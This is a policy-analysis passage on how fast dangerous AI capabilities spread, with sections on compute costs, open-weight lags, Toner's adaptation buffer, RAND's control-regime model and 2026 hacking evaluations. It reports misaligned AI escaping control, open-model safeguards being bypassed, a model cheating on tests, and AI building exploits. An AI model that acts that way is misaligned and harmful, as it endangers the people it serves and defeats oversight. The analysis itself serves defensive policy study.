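Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the computing power needed for a given score halved about every eight months, a little under a 3-fold improvement per year. Their 95% interval was 5 to 14 months, or about 5-fold to 2-fold a year. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a recalculation with updated data widened the interval to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold a year. The estimate covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns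 to predict text, so it misses later advances such as training models to reason.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models on the capability scale behind the Epoch Capabilities Index and assumed that

C = k · ln F + b

where C is a model's capability, F is the computing power used to train it, and b is the quality of its algorithms and data. They began with families of models that one developer had trained by the same method at different sizes. Since b is the same within a family, the differences between its members give k, the capability that additional computing power buys. With k known, they could work out b for all the other models. Among the best models b rose by 0.297 a year, and k averaged 0.168, so the computing power needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

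That average is based on only 12 models, all from Meta's Llama series. The rates are 4 and 5 for two of the three families and 20 for the third. Together, the 95% intervals range from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50.

A follower may improve faster than this, because it can learn from a model that already exists. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, measures catch-up directly for 2023 to 2025. Scher took a dozen score levels on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and measured the yearly reduction in the size of the smallest training run that could reach each level. The median reduction is 16-fold a year, and an average using weights Scher chose by judgement is nearly 60-fold.

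The rates for individual levels range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold. The 30,000-fold rate starts from xAI's Grok 3, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched about a week later with much less computing power. Scher points out that algorithms had not become ten times better in that week. Scher's overall guess for the following year is 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

One reader of the post called the method unreliable, arguing that newer models are better prepared for the benchmarks and that models that reason at length need less computing power for training partly because they use more for each answer. But the reader agreed that 3-fold was too low for catch-up, and forecast that the smallest training run able to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp would shrink about 13-fold between September 2025 and September 2026. Scher forecast 20-fold. Artificial Analysis has since made its index harder,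 so current scores can't be used to check these forecasts directly. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that the best closed model scored 60 in June 2026, less than DeepSeek's model had scored on the old version.

Anson Ho's tenfold estimate, which includes all stages of training, has an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. Epoch AI attributes much of the progress to better training data. Some of the progress may also depend on the size of the training run. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues compared a modern Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer was about 6 times as efficient in tiny training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. If this pattern holds, people with small budgets gain much less from new algorithms than large developers do. The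 price of a dangerous capability might then fall quickly at first and more slowly once a small training run was enough to produce it.

### From $1 billion to $10 million

If the first dangerous system costs $1 billion to train and the cost falls by a factor of g each year, the cost will reach $10 million after ln 100 / ln g years.

The numbers of organisations that could pay for a training run are guesses. Perhaps a dozen could spend $1 billion on a single run, mainly the largest American and Chinese technology companies and a few governments. Perhaps 60 could spend $100 million, and perhaps 300 could spend $10 million, which many medium-sized companies could afford. In the table, which uses these guesses, the number of organisations grows fivefold each time the cost falls tenfold.

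| Yearly fall in cost | Time to reach $100 million (60 organisations) | Time to reach $10 million (300 organisations) | Organisations double every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 11 months |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 7 months |
| 16-fold | 0.8 years | 1.7 years | 4 months |
| 60-fold | 0.6 years | 1.1 years | 3 months |

These times don't account for chips getting cheaper. Between 2006 and 2021, the number of calculations AI chips could do per dollar doubled about every two years. If that continued, the 4.2 years would shrink to 3.2, and the 1.1 years would shrink by only about a month.

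Records of actual training runs give lower numbers. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4. At least two developers have used a tenth as much for one model, and at least five have used a hundredth as much. These counts leave out companies that keep their figures secret, such as Google, and everyone who could pay for such a run but has had no reason to.

Yudkowsky's estimate of five followers in two years amounts to a doubling every nine months, which falls between the first two rows of the table. It is therefore roughly what the slower measurements imply, if money is the main thing keeping followers out.

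The cumulative risk depends heavily on which of those two rows is used. Suppose every organisation that can afford a dangerous system builds one and adds a hazard of 0.1% a year. At the 3-fold rate, the first 4.2 years contain about 375 actor-years, for a cumulative risk of 31%. At the 6-fold rate, if the number of organisations kept growing in the same way, the same period would contain about 1,800 actor-years, for a cumulative risk of 84%. The available data are not sufficient to distinguish between the two rates.

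### Downloading instead of training

Many followers don't have to train anything, because some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone can then download the model and run it without the developer's permission. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a May 2026 finding by Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI had earlier measured a gap of three months and about 7 points.

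Public benchmarks may overstate the abilities of open models, since their developers can train on the questions or on very similar ones. *How far behind are open models* records when closed and open models first reached each score on 17 benchmarks. The lag was four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. Both lags had grown since January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1. The private results could overstate the lag, because testers often use outside services that may run open models badly. But the lag may be even longer in everyday work, because large closed developers learn more from their customers.

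Open models have nevertheless become useful for serious work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (August 2026) that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the programming and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. General ability is only a rough guide to dangerous abilities such as hacking, where open models' lag may be different.

These lags are much shorter than the differences in training compute would suggest. Kimi K2.5, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, scored slightly higher on the index than xAI's Grok 4 had in July 2025. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Grok 4 took 86 times as much computing power to train. If both companies had used equally good methods and efficiency had improved 3-fold a year, Moonshot would have needed about four years to catch up, but it took less than seven months. The estimate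 for Grok 4 is speculative, and xAI may have used its chips inefficiently. Even so, a developer that uses a hundred times as much computing power as its followers can't count on a lead of several years.

### Distillation and theft

Developers can catch up cheaply through distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities and took 3% of the computing power to train. Distillation reproduces abilities that an existing model already has, so it strengthens the access effect much more than the performance effect.

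Training on a larger model's answers also requires access to that model. If a leading developer built a system that it couldn't control and kept it private, followers couldn't train on its answers and might not know that it existed. The four-month lag comes from a market in which leaders sell their best models. For a system that no leader released, the lag would probably be longer, and 3-fold or 6-fold a year would be a better guide than 60-fold. Leaders could then delay the spread by years, but not prevent it, by holding back such a system. All of them would have to hold back, because others could copy the system if even one company sold access to it.

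Even a developer that sells nothing can have its model stolen. A trained model is a file, so a thief can copy it without paying for training or waiting for training to get cheaper. Pilz and colleagues think competitors, states and major terrorist groups might try. Each new developer gives thieves another target, so a capability that one company guards well may be much easier to steal once 20 companies have an equivalent system. Publishing the weights spreads the capability even more widely, and nobody can take them back.

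### The cost of running a model

Someone who downloads or steals a model still needs chips to run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Tunguz. Even at half a byte per parameter, it needs 1.4 terabytes of memory, or 18 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Few people have that at home, but a small company could rent it. An organisation with 180 such chips could run ten copies, and one with a million could run more than 50,000. If a system becomes dangerous only when thousands of copies work together, a free download doesn't give every user the means to create that danger.

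Running costs are falling too, though more slowly than the price per word suggests. Scher estimates, as a weighted average, that the price of a given amount of text from a model of fixed ability has fallen 82-fold a year. But newer models often write much more before they answer. Scher compares two models that Alibaba released about seven and a half months apart. The newer one took about a tenth of the computing power to train and did better on tests, but it cost more to use because its answers were much longer. Gundlach and colleagues accounted for longer answers and found that the price of achieving a given benchmark result had fallen 5- to 10-fold a year.

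Scher considers running costs a minor obstacle for people with bad intentions, and cites a paper in which AI developed working software exploits for about $24 each. The argument is good for a single attack but weaker for a system that would need to do years of scientific research before it could threaten everyone.

Chips may also be hard to get at any price. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. In a shortage, companies with long-term contracts would probably get chips first, and a newcomer with $10 million might have to wait. Some of the 300 organisations in the table could then have enough money to build a dangerous system but be unable to get the chips.

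### Using an old model and launching a new one

Cheap training and free downloads lead to much more use of AI, but a year of using a lagging model carries a different kind of risk from a launch at the frontier. When a leading developer launches the most capable system so far, nobody knows how a system of that ability will behave outside the laboratory. Somebody who downloads an equally capable model four months later knows that the leader's customers have used a similar one for those four months without a catastrophe. By then, defenders also have stronger models.

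People who run the same downloaded model also share most of their risk. A hidden flaw has ten chances to arise if ten developers each train their own model, but only one if a thousand people run the same downloaded file. Longer use gives an existing flaw more opportunities to do harm, but it doesn't create another flaw.

This holds only as long as people use the model as it was released. They may retrain it, remove its safeguards, or give it better tools and many more chips. A large enough change is in effect a new draw, and open weights let thousands of people try it. The leader's safe record is also less reassuring for a downloaded model, because the leader could watch its own system and switch it off.

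The comparison also assumes that a leading developer launched first. If the leaders recognise that a system is uncontrollable and hold back, the first follower to launch such a system is at the frontier, however little it spent. It has no record of safe use to rely on, and nobody has a stronger aligned system to contain a failure. It may also know less about the danger than the developers who held back.

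## Toner's adaptation buffer and RAND's model: how long controls buy time

The delay before followers can match a leading developer also gives everyone else time to prepare. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), calls this time the adaptation buffer. During the buffer, people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and can still build defences. If the defences are ready before the capability spreads, they may prevent a catastrophe even though the AI itself is no safer.

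Toner writes about misuse, such as terrorists using AI to hack a power grid or make a biological weapon. Only some of her argument applies to misaligned AI.

### Two kinds of target

A government can regulate the most capable models of the day, or it can regulate every model that reaches a set level of ability. Toner calls these frontier targets and fixed-capability targets. Frontier targets are fairly easy to monitor because the best models need computing clusters that may contain hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. Fixed-capability targets get harder to monitor every year because the cost of a given ability keeps falling. A rule against AI that could help a novice make smallpox might apply to three companies at first and eventually to anyone with a good computer.

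Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips to uranium, which states could track and restrict to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Toner asks what would have happened if the amount of uranium needed for a bomb had kept shrinking. Inspectors could at first have monitored large stocks and enrichment plants, but they would eventually have had to monitor everyone with a big enough plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls would have become more invasive and less effective.

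Toner estimates that a task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's high-end gaming chip within only a couple of years. She gives no data for this. The four-month lag of open-weight models looks much shorter, but the best of those models still need a rack of data-centre chips. A criminal group that can rent a server may therefore get a capability after four months, while a loner with a laptop has to wait two years. Both figures could be right, but a government that planned around the two-year figure would be 20 months late in preparing for the criminal group.

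### Starting earlier and ending later

Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Governments and companies can delay the spread of a capability, for example by keeping new models private for a while. They can also forecast dangerous capabilities better, so that defenders start sooner. Her example of a forecast is OpenAI's report that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. She concluded that the buffer for that capability had already begun.

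Toner suggests some ways to use the time, though she says she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity. Governments could help power and water companies prepare for AI hackers, and developers could build new AI abilities into widely used security software before attackers get them. Governments could also prepare for biological attacks by monitoring orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many viruses.

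Toner doesn't promise that this will be enough. Somebody might find a technique that suddenly makes models people have already downloaded much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer at all. Very fast progress could also bring several new threats within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil, and in that case she is pessimistic about humanity's chances.

Suppose a new threat appears every year, the buffer for each lasts two years, and defenders need 18 months per threat but can work on only one at a time. They finish the first defence six months early, the second just in time, and the third six months late. So a buffer long enough for any single threat can be too short for a series of them.

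### Sytsma's model of a control regime

Toner doesn't say how long controls can hold. Tobias Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, describes what determines this. Each actor compares the value of an AI capability with the cost of acquiring it. As the cost falls, more actors find the capability worth acquiring, but the authorities will tolerate access by only some of them. The number who must be kept out therefore grows, and so does the enforcement needed to exclude them. The regime fails if this burden exceeds what it can sustain.

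An invented example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose a hacking system costs $100 million to acquire, and the cost falls to a third of its previous level every year. Ten organisations are willing to pay the initial price, and the regime allows all ten to have the system. Each time the cost falls by this much, the number of actors willing to pay triples. Watching and stopping each unauthorised actor costs $1 million a year.

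| Year | Cost of the system | Willing actors | Unauthorised actors | Yearly cost of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | $33 million | 30 | 20 | $20 million |
| 2 | $11 million | 90 | 80 | $80 million |
| 3 | $3.7 million | 270 | 260 | $260 million |
| 4 | $1.2 million | 810 | 800 | $800 million |

With a yearly budget of $500 million, the regime fails after about 3.6 years, even though no one has relaxed the rules. Sytsma likewise warns that controls can weaken while policy stays the same.

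Export controls and limits on cloud computing raise the cost of acquiring a capability. In the example, tripling the cost delays the failure by exactly one year. More generally, if controls multiply the cost by m and the cost falls by a factor of g each year, they buy

ln m / ln g years

If the cost fell sixfold a year instead of threefold, tripling it would cause a delay of only seven months. Sytsma notes that such controls change the decisions of actors who value the system at close to its price. A group that values the system at $40 million gives up when controls raise the price from $33 million to $100 million, but a hostile state that values it at $10 billion still buys it.

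A larger enforcement budget adds little time. Doubling the budget in the example to $1 billion a year gains about seven months. Sytsma recommends enforcement methods whose cost grows slowly as the number of actors rises. If the cost of enforcement doubled whenever the number of unauthorised actors tripled, starting from the same $20 million after one year, the original budget would be enough for 5.3 years instead of 3.6.

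Sytsma finds that a regime fails only if three conditions hold at once, and that policy can influence two of them. The invented regime fails only if the cost keeps falling, more than 510 actors eventually want the system, and enforcement becomes too expensive. A government can do little about falling costs, but it can look for cheaper enforcement, and it can reduce demand by making attacks less likely to work. For example, a hacking system is worth less to a criminal if most of his targets have fixed their software.

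Sytsma therefore wants governments to use the time gained from controls to secure the other things an attacker needs. A would-be bioterrorist with an excellent AI model still has to get biological materials, which may remain scarce and easy to control long after the model is free to download.

### Leaks and detours

Actors who can't afford to build a capability may be able to steal or copy it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic model of the decision to withhold an AI model's weights, treats the time until an actor acquires the AI model as random. It proposes that future work separate four routes: leaks, theft, independent development and release by a foreign developer. Suppose the routes are independent, and each has a constant chance of success over time and would take four years on average by itself. The first success would then come after one year on average. Blocking theft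 completely would extend this average to only 16 months, because the other three routes would stay open.

Copying is also hard to prevent. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to remove the incentive for distillation. Feldman's *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a network of resellers who illegally sell China access to top American models, which adds to the enforcement burden.

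Controls can even backfire. RAND's *Buying Time Against AI Proliferation* (2026) examines when a change in the relative cost of access moves users towards channels that society can monitor, and when it moves them away. For instance, a rule that makes a monitored service slow and expensive may persuade some customers to download an open model and run it unmonitored. The rule would reduce the use of dangerous AI through the service but speed up its spread elsewhere.

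### When defences arrive in time

Defences can close the window if people finish deploying them before the capability spreads. The time available is the warning before the first capable model appears plus the lag before others get one. If hospitals need 18 months to replace vulnerable software and the lag is four months, they have to start 14 months before the first capable model appears. A forecast that gives them an extra year's warning helps as much as delaying the spread by a year, and it doesn't require anyone to restrict access.

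Defenders often need more than 18 months. RAND (2026) recommends nine measures against AI-assisted biological attacks, including safeguards for open models, better screening of customers who buy biological materials, and rapid responses to outbreaks. Some will take years to build, test and introduce, and several lose their effect if the United States acts alone. The Wire China's *The Global AI Threat Has Arrived* (2026), an opinion piece about Claude Mythos Preview, argues that an attacker can strike software at once, but a company can take months or years to update old systems because it first has to find money, staff and approval.

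The average buffer is also a poor deadline if the buffer's length is uncertain. Suppose it averages two years and the capability is equally likely to spread in any month. Defenders who need two years then have only a 37% chance of finishing in time, and they would have to finish in about two and a half months to have a 90% chance. This assumption is probably too pessimistic where costs fall at a predictable rate, but it is reasonable for theft or a sudden leak.

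Finishing the defences on time may not be enough if they have gaps. A defence that stops 95% of attacks cuts the hazard to a twentieth, but if the number of attackers doubles every year, the hazard returns to its old level in a little over four years. Attackers may also concentrate on unprotected targets. The hazard stays low only if defenders keep closing gaps faster than new attackers arrive.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from an AI capability while taking its spread as given. It groups adaptive measures by the point at which they act. Criminals might, for example, use AI to write personalised emails that trick a weapons company's employees into giving up secrets. The company can hide employees' contact details so that the attack is harder to attempt (avoidance). It can train employees to recognise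 the emails and let only a few people see the most sensitive files (defence). It can also keep false documents on its servers so that stolen files are less useful to a foreign buyer (remedy).

These layers work no matter which developer built the AI, which matters more as the number of developers grows. Bernardi and colleagues cite a count showing that, by 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than was used to train GPT-3. Some developers release models without safeguards, and when a model does have safeguards, other people can often remove them cheaply.

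### Resilience or nonproliferation

Toner criticises the strategy of Hendrycks and colleagues. They want governments to track chips, and they want developers to protect model weights from theft and block malicious requests, much as DNA companies refuse orders for known pathogens. Toner understands this as an attempt to prevent the spread of dangerous AI indefinitely. She agrees that the threat is real, including that a single attack could kill millions, but thinks the strategy would be ineffective and would endanger freedom.

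Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan go further in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that open models and public access to the best closed ones keep the gap between frontier and widely available capabilities to a few months at most. Real nonproliferation would therefore require governments to license models, restrict open weights, and perhaps restrict customers' access to closed models. It would also be brittle because it relies on a single barrier. If a breakthrough made training much cheaper, a society that had neglected its other defences would suffer more.

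They call a government intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harms nobody has demonstrated, restricts people who are not directly responsible for them, and bypasses normal lawmaking. An American order of June 2026 seems to fit this description well. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, reports that the Commerce Secretary told Anthropic to cut off access to its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreigners, including its own employees, partly because of a disputed flaw in the safeguards. Anthropic suspended access for every customer to avoid compliance problems.

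Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience, the ability to withstand harm and adapt to it. When worms began to spread across the internet, people improved browsers and operating systems and paid outsiders to report flaws, rather than restricting computers. Tools that find flaws on a scale no human could match have been free for years, and defenders benefited because they had better access to their own systems than attackers did. But Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the change was painful, and that 15-year-olds were able to bring down leading shopping sites.

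This history is less reassuring for a pandemic, because websites can recover from a teenager's attack. Resilience also requires many authorities to cooperate, and Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the American government is bad at this. They accept some modest controls, such as voluntary tests before release that give defenders more time.

Toner finds that many supporters of nonproliferation, when pressed, want only to delay open releases by a year or two, and expect progress to be so fast that controls would not have to last long. She could accept that position herself, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about how long controls can delay those releases. A two-year delay may be worth some loss of freedom if defenders use the time, but a four-month delay would be of little use to a hospital that needs 18 months.

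### From misuse to misaligned AI

Toner says her argument does not cover AI takeover. People have long experience with the misuse of dangerous tools, but none with machines more capable than themselves.

The main problem with the adaptation buffer is that it assumes a safe first owner. A company that builds an AI able to design a virus can keep it private while others stockpile masks. But if the AI is misaligned and capable enough to escape, it endangers everyone before any follower has copied it. The lag between leaders and followers then gives defenders no time beyond whatever warning they had before somebody built the system. The lag does help if the leaders recognise the danger and don't build or run such a system, because defenders can then prepare for the first follower who does.

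Controls on large computing clusters look more promising against misaligned AI than against terrorists. They can't stop anyone from putting eight chips in a basement, but Toner thinks they could realistically limit how many developers build frontier models, and the first dangerously misaligned system would probably be a frontier model. This protection is temporary because the cost of building such a system will fall, as it does for any fixed level of capability, and Sytsma's problem of too many actors will then return.

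His model also applies here, but the willing actors are companies that want a useful product rather than terrorists who want a weapon. Many more organisations want profitable AI than want to kill people, so demand is likely to grow faster. A company may also sincerely believe that its system is safe, so officials can't pick out the dangerous buyers by looking for bad intentions.

Some physical and digital defences work against both people and AI. A laboratory that refuses to make smallpox DNA will turn down the order whether a person or an AI sends it, and well-maintained software is harder for a misaligned AI to break into, as it is for a person. But an AI far more capable than the defenders may find a way around these defences that no human attacker would have thought of.

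Bernardi and colleagues include gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers among their examples, without judging how likely it is or how well the defences would work. Avoidance and defence remain possible in such a case. The threat of punishment might make a developer more careful, though it would probably not deter the AI. Remedies can help after a failure that people can still correct, but nobody could apply them after a permanent loss of control.

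## Hacking capability in 2026: the lag between the best models and open ones

Unlike most dangerous capabilities, hacking is tested regularly, which makes it easier to say when its adaptation buffer begins. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found in April 2026 that one of them could take over a simulated company network from start to finish. Less than five months later, anyone could download a model that was about as good at some of the same tasks.

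Defenders lost their head start when open models gained this capability. A few companies had previously controlled who could use it, but now anyone with enough chips could, so the number of possible attackers rose. The window of risk will not close until defences hold against them.

### The first model to finish the attack

The simulated network, "The Last Ones", has about 20 computers. An attacker who already has access to it must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

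The network was an easy target because it had no defensive software, nobody was watching for intruders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. The model also failed to complete a second simulation, which included industrial equipment.

By May, AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial simulation in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10, so a second company had the capability almost immediately.

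AISI also uses shorter tasks to measure the length of job, in human working time, that a model can do with 80% reliability. In November 2025, it estimated that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. But only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the two models solved nearly all of those. AISI can't yet tell whether progress has permanently sped up or this was a one-time jump.

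### Who got the head start

Anthropic didn't put Mythos Preview on general sale, but gave trusted defenders access through Project Glasswing so that they could find flaws in critical software before attackers had a similar model. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic worried most about the model's ability to turn separate software flaws into a complete attack.

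They found more than 10,000 flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic. Leodex's *Anthropic launches Claude Mythos 5 for cybersecurity, Fable 5 for public* credits the model with finding 271 flaws in the Firefox browser. Both figures are for flaws discovered, and discovering a flaw protects nobody until a programmer has written a fix and users have installed it.

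Anthropic kept a similar arrangement for Mythos 5, which it offers to approved security organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and government partners. The public gets Fable 5, which has stronger safeguards.

OpenAI also separates ordinary customers from vetted ones. The public version of GPT-6 Astra has guardrails against cyberattacks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that both companies require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting flaws. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* says that OpenAI reserves its strongest hacking model, Daybreak, for trusted partners. These limits only delay wider access to such capabilities until someone else publishes an equally capable model.

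### Four to seven months

In July 2026, AISI published its first estimate of how long open-weight models take to match closed ones at hacking. For each leading open-weight model, it looked for an earlier closed model with similar results and counted the months between the two releases. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses 70 short tasks, some suitable for a technically minded beginner and some for an expert with more than ten years' experience. Each model got five attempts at every task. AISI also ran the models on its simulated networks.

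GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, matched Opus 4.6 from February on the short tasks, a lag of four months. On the simulated networks, it only matched Opus 4.5 from November, a lag of nearly seven months. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but on "The Last Ones" it did worse than a model released seven months earlier that had not been among the best. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

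Other testers got similar results. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also judged GLM-5.2 to be about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, put the lag between the best models and open ones at about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

If the length of task that the best models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, a lag of four to seven months means that open models can handle tasks between a third and a little over half as long. Open models are also cheaper. At advertised prices, a full-length run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which are both open.

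AISI considers the results from the simulated networks weaker evidence because it has few of them. It may also have slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to get the best performance from them. The largest uncertainty was about future progress. The open models had caught up only with closed models released in February or earlier, and AISI warned that this did not show whether they could match the jump closed models made in April.

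### When open models caught up

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, so a lag of four to seven months implied that an open model would match it between early August and early November. The actual date depends on which skill you measure.

| Skill | First open model reported to come close | Time after 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws in software | GLM-5.2, June | About 2 months |
| Finishing "The Last Ones" at least once | Kimi K3, July | Under 4 months |
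| Turning known flaws into working attacks | GLM-5.3, late August | Under 5 months |

The June date comes from SecureWorld's *Alert*, which cites tests by the security company Semgrep and reporting by the Wall Street Journal. Finding a flaw is only the first part of an attack, and GLM-5.2 was much weaker at the rest.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 finished "The Last Ones" in 1 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are too few to prove that it was worse than the first version of Mythos Preview, since a model that succeeds 30% of the time would succeed at most once in about 15% of such tests. But Kimi K3 completed only 17 steps on average. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also reports that, on 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's code, the best closed models gained full control in about 20 cases and Kimi K3 in none.

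Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards because it considered the model so good at exploiting flaws. When Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 on the Chrome flaws, the model built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (2026). On a harder internal test, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% of tasks and Mythos Preview in 6%. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored zero on the harder test.

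Anthropic competes with Z.ai and wants governments to take open models' dangers seriously, so its results need outside support. CAISI provides some: it also found that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks at about Mythos Preview's level. Scores may still overstate the model's ability. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the testing firm Irregular saw it succeed at multistage attacks but break its instructions in other tests.

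A broader measure gives a longer lag. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* combines several hacking benchmarks into one score and finds GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI reported this on 23 October, and six to seven months before that is late March or April, around when Mythos Preview was announced. The estimates differ partly because a lag counted from today's date, unlike one counted between release dates, keeps growing until the next open release.

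Z.ai's safeguards gave little protection once the weights were public. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past them in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts.

### Months to prepare, hours to install

Defenders have to find a flaw, write a fix and get users to install it within the head start. If the maintainers of critical software could fix 1,000 flaws a month, they would fix half of Glasswing's 10,000 in five months. Installation takes more time. If half of the machines that still lack a fix install it every month, 3% remain exposed after five months, compared with 56% if half install it every six months.

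A published fix also helps attackers, because they can compare the old code with the new and work out what was wrong. Epoch AI tested how quickly GLM-5.3 could do this with Firefox, whose developers publish changes to the code before users receive them. The model built a working attack on each of the six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, taking 12 to 48 hours each time, according to the Russian article *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026). Each attack also relied on an unpublished flaw that the model had found itself. Mozilla fixed that flaw in the version released on 27 October, after Epoch AI reported it.

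If half of the exposed machines install a fix every month, about 95% are still exposed after two days. For only 5% to be exposed after two days, half of the remaining machines would have to install the fix every 11 hours. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) now tells organisations to install fixes within hours, not days, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A browser that updates itself might manage this, but a company that takes months to update its old systems can't.

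Defenders therefore need both to repair flaws quickly and to get the fixes installed quickly. A lag of several months gives them time to repair flaws that attackers don't yet know about, but it doesn't protect a customer who waits a month to install a fix that attackers have already studied.

### Whether defence is gaining

In early autumn, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos Preview had leaked in April. GLM-5.3's weights had been public for over a month, and he saw little evidence that much had changed. At the end of October, after a flood of serious flaws in widely used software that some people called "Black October", he returned to the question in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026). He largely stands by his view but admits to being nervous. He notes that emergency response teams were overstretched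 and that the cryptocurrency exchange Binance had just suffered a major security incident, though such exchanges were frequent victims long before 2026.

A surge in disclosed software flaws can help defenders or attackers. Defenders who use AI to search their own code will report more flaws, and each one they fix is one fewer for attackers to use. But each disclosure also alerts attackers, who can exploit the flaw on any system where the fix hasn't been installed. The number of successful break-ins would therefore be a better measure of which side is ahead than the number of disclosures.

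The best evidence that browser defences can hold is that Epoch AI spent about $100,000 trying to repeat its Firefox attack against Chrome and failed, although a more capable model might succeed. Even a criminal who can attack Firefox still has to get victims to visit a malicious website and then make money from whatever the attack steals.

Open models help defenders too. The firm Vals tested models on simulated company networks, where a DeepSeek model completed 73% of the tasks and Daybreak completed 81%. The Geek reports that an attack cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model. At DeepSeek's price, a small company could afford to attack its own network every night and repair the weaknesses it found. But criminals pay the same price, and they need to find only one company that hasn't done this.

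Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* mentions an AI-powered hack that took down some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions for days. One case can't establish a trend, but it is evidence that AI-powered attacks had already caused harm.

Defenders are probably gaining an advantage in software that updates automatically and is maintained by a well-funded team. But they are probably losing in organisations with old systems and slow updates, including many hospitals and public services, because cheaper attacks reach these organisations long before better practices do.

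### The next head start

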